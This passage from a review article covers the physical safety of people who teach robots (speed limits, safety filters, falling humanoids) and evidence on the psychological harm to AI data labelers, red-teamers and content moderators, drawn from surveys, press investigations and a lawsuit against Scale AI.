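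Judging the application is a clear improvement for an ordinary robot. It is awkward for a robot in training because the teacher is changing the task program, so an application that an engineer validates in the morning could be different by the afternoon.

### Safeguards for teaching within reach

The revised standard requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, the figure OSHA had already recommended for teaching. This mainly gives people time to react. A teacher whose hand is 10 centimetres from the arm has 0.4 seconds to move it, which is enough if they are alert but not if they are distracted. Contact at this speed can still hurt, because it is above the limits just calculated for a face and a clamped hand.

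An enabling switch lets the robot move only while the teacher holds it. Many modern versions also stop the robot when the teacher squeezes hard, since a startled person may clench instead of letting go. IBF Solutions lists the enabling function as mandatory only under certain conditions.

The takeover buttons in robot learning systems can look like enabling switches but work the opposite way. In the NVIDIA system described earlier, holding the button pauses the policy, so letting go presumably returns control to it. A teacher who stumbles and drops the control would stop a robot with an enabling switch but might restart this one. Such a button is useful for collecting corrections but can't replace an enabling switch.

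The mandatory emergency stop overrides all other controls and cuts power to the motors. It can prevent a second blow or limit a slow crushing injury, but no one can press it during the 10 milliseconds of a hard impact. It also may not release a trapped person, because on many robots the brakes lock when the power goes off and hold the arm in place.

Compliant control makes the arm give way when someone pushes it. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use it to make a robot behave as though it were lighter, which raises the speed limit in the formula. Their results come from simulations, and the DLR measurements give some reason for doubt. In a hard blow to the head, the force peak had almost passed before the joint torques began to rise, and even an ideally fast collision detector did not change the injury measures. Compliant control would have to act within the same few milliseconds. It is probably most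 useful against slow pushing and clamping, while soft padding does more against a sudden blow.

Practice in simulation keeps people away from the robot during the risky early stage of training. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, discuss a proposal in which a software learner first practises with a virtual human controlled by a real person. Only behaviour that passes a safety check in the simulation would move to the real robot. This is difficult because people differ, so the method would have to model each person separately. A mixed version, with a real person in virtual reality, could capture fatigue or inattention without exposing that person to the robot.

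Distance prevents contact altogether. Scanners and light curtains can slow or stop a robot as someone approaches, and a teleoperator can work from another room, though this causes the strain and sickness already described. Neither option is possible in kinesthetic teaching.

### Does a safe demonstration produce safe behaviour?

Eder and colleagues argue that a robot taught with gentle, careful movements won't necessarily move that way itself. Their example is a 1997 experiment by Atkeson and Schaal, in which a robot watched a person swing a pendulum upright and then learned to do it. Copying the person's hand movement didn't work, because the robot gripped the pendulum differently and had a different kind of hand. The robot succeeded only by learning the goal and finding its own way to reach it. Its movement ended up quite unlike the demonstration, so a safety assessment of the person's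 movement would not have covered the robot's.

If a teacher guides the 10 kg robot at 0.2 metres per second, the contact formula gives a force of about 89 newtons for a collision with someone's chest. If later training rewards faster work and the policy speeds up to 0.8 metres per second on the same task and path, the force rises to about 358 newtons, which is well over the limit.

A single pendulum experiment can't show how often this happens. Eder and colleagues expect the gap to grow with the physical difference between teacher and robot, which makes recordings from motion-capture suits a particular concern. This source of error largely disappears in kinesthetic teaching, because the robot's own arm makes the demonstrated movement.

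In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties, so it has to perform some bad actions to learn that they are bad. This adds a danger during training itself, when the teacher may be standing next to the robot. Eder and colleagues suggest that human guidance could steer the robot towards safe actions, but they leave open how to express safety requirements in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

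They also saw early on that the standards were written for finished products. The draft of ISO/TS 15066 required the task, the workspace and the software to be complete before anyone assessed the risk. They proposed doing part of the assessment while the robot is running, with a monitor that blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule.

### A fixed layer beneath the policy

One of several ways to build such a monitor is with a safety filter, software between the learned policy and the motors. The filter checks each command from the policy against fixed limits and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within them. If the policy commands a speed of 0.9 metres per second near a teacher's chest and the limit is 0.63, the filter reduces the speed to 0.63.

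An energy tank is a budget for the energy a controller can put into a robot's movement. The software starts with a fixed amount and subtracts what the controller uses. When the budget runs out, the controller can't speed the robot up any further. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023), the limit can change with the part of the person's body closest to the robot. Zanella and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a reinforcement learning system learned its task within an energy budget. They say this approach can enforce the limit both during and after training.

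This largely solves the problem of the changing task program. Engineers can assess the fixed layer for a given tool and workplace, and its speed limit then holds whatever the policy has learned. The robot may still make mistaken movements, but the limit keeps them slow.

Slow movement is also the main drawback. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, in a workplace where the robot can't detect which part of a person it might hit, so the limit has to be safe for the face. That limit is about 0.15 metres per second for a person who can recoil and 0.10 for one who can't. For most parts of the body, this is less than a tenth of the speed that would be acceptable if the robot could detect which part it was about to hit.

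At 0.10 metres per second, a half-metre movement takes five seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds at the chest limit of 0.63 metres per second. A thousand repetitions would therefore take over an hour longer. The longer session may strain the teacher more, so a very strict speed limit could prevent one injury but cause another. Cameras that track the teacher would allow higher speeds, but many smaller companies prefer simple systems. Zanella and colleagues also consider the tracking technology not yet reliable enough for most factories.

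The layer also restricts where the arm can go. It can rule out the last few centimetres of the arm's reach with little effect on the robot's work. Keeping the robot away from every surface where it could trap a hand would be much harder, because assembly consists largely of pressing parts into fixtures. Near those surfaces, the layer has to limit force and speed while still allowing contact.

A safety layer depends on engineers giving it accurate figures. If the value for the robot's mass is wrong, or the tool is sharper than they expected, the limit will be too generous. Limiting energy alone isn't enough, because a robot that releases a permitted amount very suddenly can still move dangerously. The hardware also has to be reliable. IBF Solutions gives the default requirement for the reduced-speed function as performance level d, the second highest of five grades of reliability. A filter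 that runs on the same laboratory computer as the policy would be unlikely to qualify.

None of these limits address sustained contact, which is a hazard of kinesthetic teaching. Zanella and colleagues note that guiding a robot's arm by hand may strain muscles and joints without any collision, and that current standards pay little attention to this kind of contact.

### Robots that have to balance

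An emergency stop that cuts the power works well for an arm bolted to a table, because the brakes hold the arm still. A humanoid robot stands on two small feet with most of its weight high above them, and it stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections. When an emergency stop cuts the power, the corrections stop too, and the robot buckles at the knees or topples over.

By a rough calculation, if a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg topples with its joints locked, its head will have moved 0.85 metres sideways by the time it has tilted 30 degrees. The head will then be travelling at about 2.6 metres per second, with an effective mass of around 20 kg. The chest limit for that mass is 0.48 metres per second, so someone standing within arm's length would be hit at more than five times the permitted speed. A robot that folds at the knees would fall differently and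 perhaps hit less hard.

A controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits before the power goes off, prevents a fall but takes time and depends on the system that may have just failed. During training, the more reliable precautions are an overhead harness that can hold the robot's full weight and a clear area around it at least as wide as the robot is tall. Someone who has to touch the robot to teach it can't stay outside that area and must rely on the harness.

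The current industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, doesn't specify how such a robot should stop. According to ISO's summary (2025), its scope excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, as well as consumer products and places open to the public. A company can use the standard's force limits for a humanoid's arms, but the standard includes little about falling. In 2025 an ISO group began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

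## Surveys and interviews with labelers and red-teamers

Most evidence on psychological harm comes from asking workers how they feel, because the effects of reading abusive text can't be tested on a dummy the way engineers test how badly a robot's blow would hurt a person.

Researchers have rarely surveyed or interviewed the people who train AI models. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports only a few very recent attempts to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and little agreement on what to measure. Researchers have studied labelers who compare ordinary chatbot answers even less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is no direct evidence about preference raters. Research on content moderators partly fills the gap, because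 there is more of it and moderators see similar material, often for longer.

### Labelers of toxic text

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, tested ways to make a language model less abusive. Contractors from Google's internal labeling service judged the results by reading a prompt and the model's continuation, then marking the continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or uncertain. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion.

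The labelers also occasionally answered a question about whether this task harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without negative language. Of those who answered, 30.2% said "much more", 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% said about the same and 11.3% said less.

These are high figures for a fairly mild version of the work. The labelers saw only text, and the researchers made sure that no more than 30% of it scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The contractors were paid for their time rather than per item, and their training included a module on well-being. They could split their day between this task and others without toxic content, or decline the task altogether, as some did.

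However, the percentages use each person's most negative answer. Labelers saw the question after their first 100 items and then about every two and three-quarter hours, so most answered more than once. Someone with a one-in-five chance of answering "much more" each time would have a 59% chance of giving that answer at least once in four times. The figures therefore show how many labelers ever felt this way, and the share who usually did is probably smaller. Anyone who gave up before the hundredth item would be missing, which could make the figures too low.

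The number of respondents is also unclear. Welbl and colleagues mention a pool of 49 labelers, but their percentages fit 53 people, divided into groups of 16, 17, 14 and 6, and don't fit 49. Even a random sample of 53 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the "much more" figure. The question was also a comparison, so someone who finds ordinary labeling harmless might answer "much more" after an unpleasant afternoon, and so might someone who has nightmares.

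### Whose mood the Anthropic survey measured

The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues seems to point the opposite way, but its mood scores come from people who reviewed the attacks, not those who made them. After the attacks were over, these reviewers read a sample of 1,000 conversations, rated how successful each attack had been and tagged its topic. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 survey responses, compared with 324 people who had made attacks. Ganguli and colleagues nevertheless write that their red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, and Pendse and colleagues repeat this as a finding about red-teamers.

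In the survey, the reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73. One reviewer commented, "These tasks are so fun, thank you :)".

This is good evidence that most responses were calm, but a few could still have been very negative. A mean of 0.31 across 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could come from 15 slightly upset responses or from almost four at the top of the scale. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it by hand over the same chat channel they used for the reviewers' instructions, so someone who was struggling may not have replied.

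Everyone received a content warning and advice to take breaks, go for a walk or alternate with milder tasks, but the reviewers had better protection than most attackers. They couldn't choose their topics as the attackers could, so they saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour and could talk to each other and to the researchers every day.

Of the 324 attackers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Safety professionals had told Ganguli and colleagues that quotas add to the stress of harmful content, and the researchers cite hourly pay as a protection. They paid hourly for the review task, but most attackers were paid by the set and so earned more by working faster.

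The 50 or so workers who made 80% of the attacks averaged roughly 620 conversations each, compared with about 28 for the others. With eight answers per conversation, a heavy contributor could have read nearly 5,000. That figure probably overstates the strain on some workers, who needed little imagination because they reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Still, an average mood score for all 324 people would mostly have described the light contributors.

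### Hours, sleep and therapy in AURA

Zhang and colleagues collected their data between June and August 2023, when few people did red-teaming full time. They recruited through contacts at technology companies and their contractors. Of the 67 people in the survey, nine did red-teaming, and only four of those did it exclusively. The researchers also interviewed 22 people, seven of whom did some red-teaming.

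About 61% of those surveyed reviewed or generated the content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and 45% did so for more than four hours a day without a break. The red-teamers did so for a median of 15 hours a week and one and a half hours a day without a break.

Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Sleep was worse among those with more weekly hours of exposure (a correlation of 0.36) and those with longer unbroken stretches (0.43). These relationships are moderate, with about 13% and 18% of the variation shared between the measures, and long hours can disturb sleep whatever the work involves. The higher correlation for unbroken hours suggests that breaks may help, but with 67 people the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

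Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. As with the Anthropic scores, some people were doing much worse than the average. Two respondents often relived past decisions outside work, with intrusive thoughts and guilt. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories involving child endangerment or severe violence.

All 67 reported having access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 (72%) had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. The rate of use doesn't measure the rate of illness, because people may use support more when the service is good and less when they don't feel entitled to it. One interviewee hadn't joined because they didn't feel affected enough. Another said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning outside contractors.

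Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce harmful output. This finding comes from workers' own descriptions, and the paper doesn't report how many felt this way. Pendse and colleagues later restate it without the "could", presenting a possible reaction as a general pattern.

In a follow-up workshop, 14 content workers voted on which of the study's conclusions were accurate, and the finding about moral injury was among the three with the weakest agreement. Only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer, so the vote mainly reflects the views of moderators, annotators and their managers, who may never have had to provoke a model.

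### Distress before and after a session

The clearest measurement of red-teamers themselves comes from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, who are often stereotyped in Korea as inferior to graduates of Seoul universities. Each person spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this stereotype. Together they made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful.

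Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average increase was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. If the changes followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 17 of the 20 people ended the session more distressed. Negative mood rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their personal self-esteem and positive mood did not clearly change.

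Five participants' reactions, which included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well, led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. People can evidently want to continue a task that upsets them, so the cheerful comments from Anthropic's reviewers don't rule out distress.

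Frustration and effort seemed to matter more than success. Participants who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative mood, and those who put in more effort tended to lose more self-esteem. Kim and colleagues report no link between the number of successful attacks and distress, so their results don't support the AURA finding that success makes people feel worse. But with only 20 participants and many possible pairs of measures, the study could have missed a real link, and some of the links it reported could be due to chance.

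The study had no comparison group, so the distress might have come from spending 45 minutes on any difficult task, or from just reading the same insults. Participants were also testing a stereotype about themselves, which most red-teamers don't do. On the other hand, the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and who might have reacted more strongly. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the task, so the study didn't measure whether the distress lasted, though nobody later told the researchers that it had.

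### Is playing the attacker a separate hazard?

Pendse and colleagues argue that there is a separate hazard because taking part in something harmful can change how people see themselves. They draw on the idea of moral injury and on a theory by the psychologist Higgins, who traced guilt, shame and anxiety to a gap between who people believe they are and who they think they should be.

Pendse and colleagues' best support for a difference between doing and seeing comes from research on soldiers. In several studies, American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. This adjustment separates the effect of acting from the effect of witnessing. Pendse and colleagues also cite high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts among slaughterhouse workers, but the physical demands of the job could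 also contribute to these symptoms.

Both groups had actually killed, however, whereas someone who persuades a chatbot to write an insult knows they have harmed nobody. The research on perpetrators makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it operates in cases this mild.

Pendse and colleagues rely on the virtual obedience experiment by Slater and colleagues to connect real harm with simulated harm. They say such simulations can create "extended states of distress", which goes beyond the stress responses the experiment recorded. The experiment also had an imaginary victim, whereas many red-team prompts, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb, have no victim.

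Evidence from acting is in some ways closer to red-teaming, because actors also play a part that everyone knows to be false. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. They propose adapting actors' methods of leaving a role behind. But these are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens, and the actors played people who suffered rather than people who caused suffering.

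One AURA interviewee, a red-teamer, sometimes worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to be able to think, "I didn't come up with this." This is a small piece of direct evidence that writing the prompts, and not only reading the model's answers, can cause distress.

Playing the attacker could also be easier than viewing. Attackers often choose the topic and know roughly what is coming, while a moderator may have no idea what the next video contains. A sense of purpose may help too. Kim and colleagues found that participants felt more capable and saw themselves as protecting others from AI harm, even though their distress had risen.

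An experiment could separate these effects by having one group write its own attacks, another run the same attacks from a list, and a third only read the resulting conversations. If the writers were more distressed than the people running the list, the difference would come from inventing the attacks, since both groups would see the same answers. Ganguli and colleagues nearly had the data for a rougher version, because their attackers and reviewers dealt with some of the same conversations, but they published mood scores only for the reviewers. Role-play is plausibly an extra hazard, but its size will remain unknown until someone makes this comparison.

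### What surveys of content moderators found

Pendse and colleagues also misread a survey when they say that 93.1% of 188 content moderators had moderate to severe levels of persistent distress. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range and 6.9% in the healthy range. The 93.1% is everyone outside the healthy range, including people with low or mild distress. "Persistent" is also wrong, because the questionnaire asked about the past week.

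The correct figures are still worrying. About 53% of the moderators scored above the cutoff that separates people in clinical care from the general population, and 27.4% had low well-being, compared with about 15% of a typical community sample. Spence and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, so they can't say how well these moderators represent the rest. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 167 finished it.

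Moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. The effect of exposure was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that good working conditions reduce the effect of the content.

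That may be true, but something else could explain the result. Employers who show people the worst material every day may also tend to discourage breaks and give no feedback. Exposure would then seem to matter until the analysis accounted for working conditions, even if supportive colleagues did nothing to make disturbing images easier to bear. To show a softening effect, researchers would have to find that the same exposure does less damage to moderators with supportive colleagues than to those without. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that guilt about breaks might also be a symptom of distress.

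*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) repeated the survey inside one international company and mostly reproduced the earlier results. More than a quarter of moderators had moderate to severe distress, and a quarter had low well-being. The similar figures are reassuring because the study recruited moderators in a different way.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) added clinical interviews and a comparison group. They first surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cutoff for depression. The researchers then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and technology support workers who didn't expect to see distressing content. The two groups had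 similar pay, education and working hours.

On the PTSD questionnaire, five of the 19 American moderators (26%) scored above the cutoff. Trained interviewers who assessed the same people diagnosed current PTSD in only one. A questionnaire cutoff is meant to identify people who need further assessment, so rates based on it can greatly overstate the number with the disorder. Most surveys of moderators use only questionnaires.

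Interviewers gave moderators an average PTSD severity score of 5.61 on a scale that runs to 80, which is low but much higher than the comparison group's 0.04. Part of this gap may come from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying traumatic experience. Repeated exposure at work counts as one, so all 19 moderators qualified, but only one comparison worker did. That worker scored 1, and the group's average would be 0.04 if the other 25 were counted as zero.

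Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but this estimate is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. Three months later, the difference had disappeared. On the questionnaires, 31% of the comparison group were above the cutoff for depression and 38.5% reported hazardous drinking, compared with 10.5% of moderators. The comparison group's results may partly reflect the strain of customer support, but they also fit the idea that repetitive data work can wear people down even without disturbing content.

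### Why the results differ

The main studies produced such different pictures partly because they measured different things.

| Study | People who answered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | About 50 labelers of toxic text | Comparison with similar tasks | 62% said it was worse for them at least once |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 15 reviewers of red-team attacks | Mood after tasks | Low negative emotion |
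| Zhang and colleagues | 67 content workers, 9 of them red-teamers | Hours, sleep, nightmares | Fair to good sleep, nightmares rare |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 red-teamers | Distress before and after 45 minutes | Large short-term increase |
| Spence and colleagues | 188 content moderators | Distress in the past week | 34.6% moderate to severe |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 19 US content moderators | PTSD questionnaire and interview | 26% above cutoff, 5% diagnosed |

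The content varied widely in severity. Almost two thirds of the international moderators in the study by Gauthier and colleagues handled material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. In the Anthropic sample, the most common attacks tried to elicit discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence, while child abuse was among the less common topics. The Anthropic sample also consisted of text conversations with 2022 models. People who test image or video generators today may see material much closer to what moderators see, so the low scores from that study shouldn't reassure them.

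Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and their daily hours of distressing content, perhaps because employers had capped those hours and most moderators worked within a narrow range. A study in which nearly everyone sees two to four hours a day can't show the effect of eight. Spence and colleagues studied a much wider range of exposure, from daily to less than monthly, and found a link before they adjusted for working conditions.

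Having a choice about the work probably matters too, although none of these studies tested it. Anthropic's attackers chose their topics, its reviewers could skip conversations, and DeepMind's labelers could move to other work. DeepMind's labelers still reported more harm than Anthropic's reviewers did. But one group compared tasks while the other rated emotions, so the results can't show which set of protections worked better.

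Employment conditions affect both the work and how workers answer questions about it. Nearly 80% of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the American ones earned $90,000 or more. A well-paid employee can leave a distressing job more easily than someone with few alternatives. Crowdworkers who depend on a company for their next task may also hesitate to tell it that an earlier one upset them, even on an anonymous form.

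Surveys of current workers can understate distress because they miss people who have left. If 100 people start a labeling job, 30 become seriously distressed and 20 of those leave, a survey of the remaining 80 would find ten distressed people, or 12.5%, although 30% of those who started became distressed. Spence and colleagues found no relationship between distress and time in the job, and suggest that this may be because the people who can cope are the ones who stay. A survey about mental health can also overstate harm if it attracts people who already have something to report.

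Interviews avoid some of these problems, but they can't show how common illness is. Ren and colleagues, for example, asked red-teamers how their organisations protected their mental health and what their leaders did to support them. Such questions can reveal a missing safeguard or an unexpected reaction.

The lack of a baseline is harder to work around. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 58% of the American moderators had a past diagnosis of major depression, compared with 27% of the other workers. The researchers didn't assess anyone before they started the work, so they can't tell how many became depressed because of the job and how many had been depressed before they took it.

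Longer studies have begun to appear. Gauthier and colleagues followed their American participants for three months and found that frequent negative thoughts and a habit of avoiding problems predicted later symptoms, while working conditions at the start did not. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) tracks moderators for 18 months, long enough to detect slow changes. Its participants were using a psychological support programme during the study, so any change could come from the job, the programme or both.

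Nothing comparable seems to exist for red-teamers or for labelers who compare chatbot answers. A labeling company could collect much of the missing data at little cost by giving recruits a short questionnaire before their first shift, repeating it every few months, and sending it once more to those who leave.

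## Workers' accounts, press investigations and lawsuits

Developers themselves ran several of the surveys of labelers, and the AURA researchers recruited participants through industry contacts. Such studies can easily miss outsourced workers whose employers don't want them to talk. Most public information about these workers comes from journalists, unions and lawsuits.

### OpenAI's text labelers in Kenya

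The best-documented project is one that Perrigo (2023) investigated for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. OpenAI wanted software that could recognise abusive text, so that it could remove such text from training data and stop ChatGPT from producing it. The software had to learn from labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail.

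About three dozen people worked in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them, all anonymously, and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred. One kept seeing a scene he had read about, in which a man had sex with a dog in front of a child, and called the experience "torture".

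Sama disputed several parts of their account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

At 250 passages a shift, a labeler has about two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight at Sama's figure of 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words, which takes an ordinary reader about four minutes, so the workers' figures would have forced them to rush the long ones. Three of the four workers gave the higher range, so it doesn't depend on one person's memory. Sama's figure leaves time to pause after a disturbing passage, but a labeler would still have read about 350 passages in a five-day week.

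Junior labelers received a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, so anyone who moved to milder work would have lost nearly 30% of that fixed pay. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that workers had one-to-one counselling and a limit on their exposure, and could opt out without penalty. It also said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. If the workers are right, OpenAI was misinformed about conditions on the project.

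OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labelers took home. Sama replied that this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Its reply reasonably answers the suggestion that it kept the whole difference, but doesn't explain why so little of the money went to the labelers.

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for a separate OpenAI project. It delivered 1,400, some of which it had categorised as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it never wanted images of that kind and that there had been a miscommunication. Within weeks, Sama ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, citing the request for illegal images. Employees heard that the real reason was bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which summarises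 the TIME investigation.

### Confusion with social media moderation

Sama's staff in Nairobi also moderated Facebook posts, and later articles often mix up the two jobs. Columbia Journalism Review treats Perrigo's Facebook and OpenAI investigations as separate stories and credits the Facebook one with leading to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise. In *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet*, published by Think Global Health, Nsoesie and Abdelkadir cite TIME as showing that OpenAI's Kenyan workers screened sexually violent imagery of minors, but the labelers Perrigo interviewed had mainly read text.

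The same article reports a survey of 134 content moderators from 12 African countries, more than half of whom had moderate to severe distress. The survey can't be used to estimate how many AI labelers in those countries are distressed, even if they work for the same contractors. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which fits the suspicion that surveys of current staff miss some of the people the job has hurt most. The same pattern may hold for AI labelers.

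### Research by unions and workers

The largest recent study of American workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also spent eight unpaid hours waiting would average about $11.76 an hour.

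More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work. About 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

The union concludes that workers have little or no access to mental health benefits. Its summary cites the 23% who had health insurance from their employer. This figure is a weak measure of access, because people can get insurance elsewhere, and some respondents were on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The figure also doesn't measure distress. The survey is much better evidence of poor conditions than of psychological injury.

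The Data Workers' Inquiry gives workers more control over the research. Nineteen data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions, studied their workplaces with colleagues, and published the results as reports, films and comics. Colleagues may tell each other things they wouldn't tell a researcher sent by their employer. But the inquiries cover different questions, so nobody can combine their results to estimate how common a problem is.

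Several of the Kenyan inquiries are about Facebook moderation, while those closer to AI training focus on pay, hours and preparation. Yasser Yousef Alrayes made a short film about the inadequate training of data workers in Syria, a complaint also found in the American survey. Roukaya al-Hammada's "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks" describes Syrian refugees in Lebanon who label data.

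One of the inquiry's contributors, Michael Geoffrey Asia, is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he describes spending eight hours a day labeling every frame of pornographic videos for an AI data company. After that he worked a second job, chatting with people who thought they were talking to an AI companion, and had to switch between personas of different sexes. Koebler reports that after months of this, Asia had insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems. "My body is like, not functioning at all," Asia told him.

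His account is detailed and believable, but it can't show which job harmed him. The first exposed him to explicit images, and the second required him to keep up intimate conversations with strangers under a false identity. If the second shift was as long as the first, he was working sixteen hours a day, which could cause insomnia on its own. The association is campaigning for better pay, benefits and mental health services, and for an end to harsh secrecy agreements.

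### People who rate Google's models and Grok

In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation based on accounts from ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, said she had received no warning that the job would include violent and sexual material. She also had panic attacks, which she linked to the pressure of finishing dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each, so they may have been caused more by the time limits than by the material.

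Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. The reply is relevant to how much influence the raters have, but it doesn't answer the complaint about warnings.

In the Communications Workers of America study, Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater who works on Google products, said he wanted the public to know that the people behind these systems are "low paid people who are not even treated as humans".

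The same month, Business Insider reported on people who train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Of more than 30 current and former workers it spoke to, 12 had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These workers came from various projects, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole workforce, nor does it measure how many people were harmed. Still, labelers can encounter severe content without being assigned to a safety project, because users ask for it.

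### Schuster v. Scale AI

On January 17, 2025, workers who had trained AI models for the data company Scale AI filed a proposed class action in federal court in northern California. They sued Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI, according to Morgante's *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (2025). All Global News reported in *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month* that all six plaintiffs had worked on Scale's Outlier platform.

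The workers describe something close to red-teaming. They say they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse. Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm that advises employers, summarises further allegations that conversations on subjects such as suicide and child sexual assault lasted for hours, and that the workers had to stay attentive because the model kept generating follow-up questions. If this is accurate, they were producing harmful material as well as reading it, a combination that Pendse and colleagues believe carries extra risk.

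The plaintiffs say they developed PTSD, depression and anxiety. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the further harm people suffer when an organisation fails to prevent or properly respond to highly distressing working conditions.

The plaintiffs' main legal claim is negligence. To win, they must generally prove that the companies owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an actual injury. They argue that the companies misled them about the job during recruitment, gave too little warning or support, ignored requests for help and retaliated against people who complained. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

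Causation may well be the hardest part to prove, because the plaintiffs have to separate the effect of the prompts from that of everything else in their lives. They are asking for damages, better safety measures and a medical monitoring programme. Regular checks on a large group of former red-teamers would also produce some of the long-term data that researchers lack.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company would defend itself vigorously. He said contributors get advance warning of sensitive content, can withdraw from a task at any time, and have access to health and wellness resources. He also said Scale doesn't take on projects involving child sexual abuse material. He criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, because a judge had dismissed their earlier case against OpenAI and Microsoft and called the complaint "needlessly long". His criticism of the earlier complaint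 is fair, but it isn't relevant to whether Scale warned its workers.

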